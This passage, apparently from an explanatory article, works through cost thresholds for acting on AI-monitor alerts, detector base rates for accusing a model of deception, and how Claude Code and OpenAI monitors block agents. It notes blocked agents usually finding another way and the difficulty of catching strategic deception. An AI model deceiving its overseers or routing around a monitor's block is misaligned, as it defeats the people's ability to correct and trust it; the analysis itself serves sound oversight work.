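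The appropriate threshold depends on what happens to a flagged case. Let p be the probability that a case is misbehavior, C_F the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_M the net saving from acting on a real one. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which gives the rule

act if p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

A review costs the same whether or not the case is real. If it costs c and catching a real case prevents harm worth H, then C_F is c and C_M is H − c, so the threshold is c / H. With a $5 review and $1,000 of preventable harm, a case is worth reviewing if it has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. If reviewers recognized only 13.6% of real cases, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to 3.7%.

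The rule applies to each alert individually, not to the average alert. In the earlier example, 9 of 500 alerts were real, so reviewing them all at $5 each costs about $278 per real case found. But suppose 8 of the 9 were among the 100 highest-scoring alerts. Reviewing the other 400 would cost $2,000 and prevent $1,000 of harm, so the team should stop after the first 100, even though the average precision of 1.8% is well above the threshold.

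The table applies the rule to three actions, using invented costs. The last column gives the raw score that a calibrated detector trained on a balanced set would need to assign if 1 in 1,000 cases were misbehavior.

| Action | Assumed costs | Probability needed | Raw score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the case to a reviewer | Preventable harm is 200 times the cost of a review | 0.5% | 0.83 |
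| Block a user | A wrongful block costs as much as a correct one saves | 50% | 0.999 |
| Accuse a model of deception | A false accusation costs 19 times what a correct one saves | 95% | 0.99995 |

A block does less harm when the user can easily recover from it. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm usually means one retry. The session falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At Gusto, one of the companies using it, about 10% of sessions include a block. If a block ended the session, users would find that intolerable unless most blocks were correct. OpenAI's monitor for customers' agents is more disruptive, because customers have no general way to resume a conversation that it stops. Its correct blocks are also less useful, because it runs alongside the agent and a harmful action may already be complete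 when the stop arrives.

A rare-event detector's flag must be very strong evidence to justify an accusation. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this point about tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released. If 1% of defendants would do so, a tool must flag them at at least 99 times the rate it flags the others for half of its flags to be right. For 95% precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio must be about 19,000. To reach that ratio, a deception detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate below 0.005%, and a tester would need about 63,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

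Human review can supply the missing evidence when the facts can be checked, such as whether an agent deleted a file without permission. It helps less with strategic deception because, as Smith and colleagues argue, reviewers often can't tell whether a model believed what it said or was playing a role. OpenAI sensibly tells customers that a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, not that the agent violated its instructions.

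Researchers can make a sound estimate of how often a model deceives people even when they are unsure about individual cases, provided they correct the total for false alarms and misses.
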